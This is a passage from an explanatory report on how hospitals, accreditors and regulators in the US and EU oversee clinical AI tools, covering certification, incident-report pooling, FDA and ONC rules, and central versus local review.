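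In September, the Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool, which populations they checked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After launch, hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.

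This is sensible advice, but a hospital could follow it and still use a bad tool. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and it qualifies many recommendations with "as appropriate" or "when possible". The authors say they do not intend the guidance to validate the tools.

The Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification in mid-2026. Any healthcare organisation can apply, and the programme does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman adds that the programme does not assess whether a particular use of a tool is appropriate.

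Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, became the first to earn the certification that July. DHInsights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports the health system as saying that every tool is traced as in a hospital survey. In an ordinary survey, inspectors follow a patient's path through the hospital and ask staff what they do at each step. Tracing a sepsis score this way could reveal that nobody on the night shift answers its alerts, even though the written policy looks excellent. Inspectors would learn the score's sensitivity only if someone had measured it.

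URAC, another accreditor, has a programme with separate modules for organisations that use AI and companies that develop it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, the programme examines risk management, business management and performance monitoring. The first three companies earned accreditation in August 2026 (URAC, 2026). One of them, SandsRx, uses AI in pharmacy operations. Eight organisations had earned accreditation by early September.

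URAC advertises the accreditation as a way for organisations to show that their AI systems are "safe, ethical and patient-centered". On the same web page, URAC says that accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". A patient who saw the seal would probably believe the advertisement, but the disclaimer more accurately describes what URAC checked.

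Accreditation is most useful at a hospital that has no list of its AI tools and nobody responsible for them, because an inspector can notice both gaps in a day. It is much less likely to expose a fault like the one in the cost-based risk score, because the hospital's accuracy reports could all have looked good despite it.

### Pooling incident reports

The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to share reports of AI incidents. A hospital would record the event in its own safety system, remove details that identify the patient, and send the report to an independent organisation, such as one of the federally listed Patient Safety Organizations, which collect confidential reports. That organisation would look for patterns and warn other hospitals without naming the one that reported the event. If the tool is a regulated device, the hospital should also report the event to the FDA. CHAI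 is planning its own registry.

Suppose a software update makes a sepsis score ignore some laboratory results. Each of 40 hospitals sees one unexplained late treatment in three months and blames a busy night. Someone who received all 40 reports and saw that they involved the same version of the score would suspect the update at once.

The pool's value depends on the reports hospitals submit. Forms with no category for AI, like those in the veterans' hospitals, would be of little use to a national organisation. Reporting is also voluntary, so a hospital that reports no AI errors may have had none or may never have looked for them. Without knowing how often hospitals use each tool, analysts cannot tell whether a tool with many reports is dangerous or just widely used.

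Hospitals may withhold safety information because they fear lawsuits. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share it. But secrecy can also protect a vendor whose product keeps failing. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the tool's name and version while keeping the hospital's name confidential.

### What regulators require of vendors and hospitals

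Only a government can force every vendor to provide evidence, but American rules leave large gaps. Several federal agencies split responsibility, and Joyce and colleagues note that the FDA has no authority over many administrative and note-writing tools, some of which no federal regulation covers.

Tools that do the same job can face different rules. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, compared two products for detecting sepsis, Epic's model and AWARE. The FDA treated AWARE as a moderate-to-high-risk device, while hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model without FDA clearance.

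The difference comes from the exclusion for software that lets clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. In 2019 the FDA proposed to distinguish software that only recommends from software that drives a decision. Zhang and colleagues considered this distinction too vague, because a wrong recommendation can also delay treatment. They added that a clinician cannot correct a bias in the training data by reviewing one recommendation. The FDA has since revised its guidance, but it cannot change the exclusion that way, because the exclusion is set by an act of Congress.

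Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had partly filled the gap through its certification of electronic record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that these requirements applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, so they did not cover every AI product a hospital might buy.

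In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, published in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it still removes the model cards. The rule takes effect at the end of December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

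ONC proposed dropping the model cards because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues more generally that fewer requirements will give developers more time to meet the needs of doctors and hospitals, and will increase competition. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, though only part of that comes from dropping the model cards.

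The first reason has some merit, since a nurse answering an alert is unlikely to read 31 facts about the tool behind it. But a hospital AI committee has time to read them before buying the tool, and could learn which patients the developers left out. ONC proposed to remove the requirement less than a year after it took effect, so there was little time to find out whether many committees used the model cards this way.

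Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses, a pre-purchase checklist, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A large health system can threaten to buy from someone else, but a rural hospital with one record vendor has little leverage to get the information that a federal rule gave both of them.

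The European Union puts duties on hospitals as well as vendors. Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the system appears dangerous, the organisation must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these protections, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into medical devices. The deadline is 2 December 2027 for some other high-risk uses, a group that includes emergency patient triage in the original act. The protections were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines are not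 ready.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that rules on staff's understanding of AI already apply. The new law also gives organisations more freedom to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. That should make it easier for a European hospital to compare a tool's accuracy across ethnic groups, which requires knowing each patient's ethnic group.

### Approving the organisation instead of each tool

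Regulators may never have enough staff to examine every alert that a hospital or record vendor creates. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that they approve "AI-ready" organisations, which could then introduce tools without a separate review of each one. A regulator would examine five things:

- Whether the hospital's computer systems are reliable and its data good enough
- Whether the software supplier responds quickly to safety problems
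- Whether the hospital has procedures for testing tools and monitoring them in use
- Whether outsiders can see summaries of the data, test results, safety incidents and near misses
- Whether staff have the training and the mix of skills to use AI safely

Zhang and colleagues propose something similar to the Joint Commission's certification, but they want a regulator to make the requirements compulsory. They would also open test results to external review, so that outsiders could find faults the hospital missed. The proposal would cover tools that hospitals build themselves, and updates would not have to wait in a national queue.

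Zhang and colleagues worry most that smaller hospitals serving disadvantaged patients would fail to qualify for approval. Richer hospitals are already more likely to test their models, and requiring hospitals to be approved could turn that gap into a legal barrier. Zhang and colleagues recommend that hospitals pool data and expertise. They also point out that the FDA and its European and British counterparts have not traditionally approved organisations, so a government would have to expand an agency's powers or create a new agency.

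A capable organisation can also make bad decisions. The University of Michigan would surely have qualified as AI-ready, yet it was slow to replace Epic's original sepsis model after its own researchers had exposed its weakness. An approval system would need to check both whether an organisation could detect bad results and what it did about them.

### Central or local control?

The case for central oversight is that one good test can serve hundreds of hospitals. A central body can collect data on enough patients to examine small groups, employ specialists whom a small hospital couldn't hire, and refuse a vendor that won't provide evidence. Without it, each hospital would have to repeat the same work, and many wouldn't.

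The case for local oversight is that a tool's performance depends on where staff use it, as the tests of Epic's original sepsis model showed. A national laboratory also cannot know that one hospital has renamed a blood test, or that another has no doctor free to answer alerts at night.

A central reviewer's mistake also affects more hospitals. In an invented example, a vendor offers a faulty tool to 100 hospitals. A hospital reviewing the tool alone has a 30% chance of missing the fault, while a national laboratory has a 10% chance. The table treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent.

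| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals that use the faulty tool | Chance that all 100 use it |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital decides alone | 30 | Almost zero |
| The laboratory decides for everyone | 10 | 10% |
| The laboratory decides first, then each hospital checks as carefully as before | 3 | Almost zero |
| The laboratory decides first, then hospitals trust it and miss 80% of faults | 8 | Almost zero |

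The laboratory does better on average than hospitals working separately, but its failures affect every hospital. Combining the two works best, provided that hospitals keep doing their own checks. If they treat the laboratory's approval as proof of safety, most of the benefit of the second check is lost. This resembles automation bias, except that people rely too heavily on a certificate rather than a machine's output.

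The first row also leaves out the possibility that hospitals share their results. If each hospital decides alone, about 70 of them find the fault, and if they told the other 30, hardly any would use the tool. Sharing results could therefore prevent much of the harm without giving a central body the power to decide. Joyce and colleagues propose that hospitals connect their lists of AI tools and choose which safety information to share with whom.

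A central laboratory could sensibly do the work that is the same for every hospital: checking what a tool predicts, testing it on pooled data from many groups of patients, and getting documents from the vendor. Each hospital would check its own data feed, run the tool silently, set the alert threshold and watch how staff respond. The laboratory should list what it did not test, so that hospitals don't assume it has done their share of the work. Small hospitals would still need help with the local work, perhaps from specialists who travel between them.

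### What central reviewers have found

It is too early to know whether accreditation prevents harm, because the first health system earned the Joint Commission's AI certification only in July 2026. The number of accredited organisations measures a programme's popularity and the time saved by using a single board measures its efficiency, but showing better detection would require comparing the faults that different reviewers find. *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Lin, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes hospitals and regulators as still working out how best to ensure that these tools are safe, effective and fair.

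New Zealand's review of the mortality algorithm is a promising example because the national group identified dangers that an accuracy check alone would not have revealed. However, WHO doesn't report what happened to the algorithm afterwards, or whether a local committee had already examined it and missed those dangers.

The inspector general's review of the chat tools in veterans' hospitals is the clearest example of an outside reviewer finding something that insiders had missed, although it found a gap in oversight, not a documented injury. The case also supports critics of central control, because the department's AI leaders had classified the tools for the whole health service, so the same weakness affected all its hospitals.

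A shared laboratory could measure directly what local committees miss. It would test a random sample of tools that hospitals had already approved, using pooled data, and publish how many it would have rejected and why. The hospitals could then rerun the rejected tools on their own patients, which would show whether the laboratory had found real faults or only failed to reproduce local conditions.
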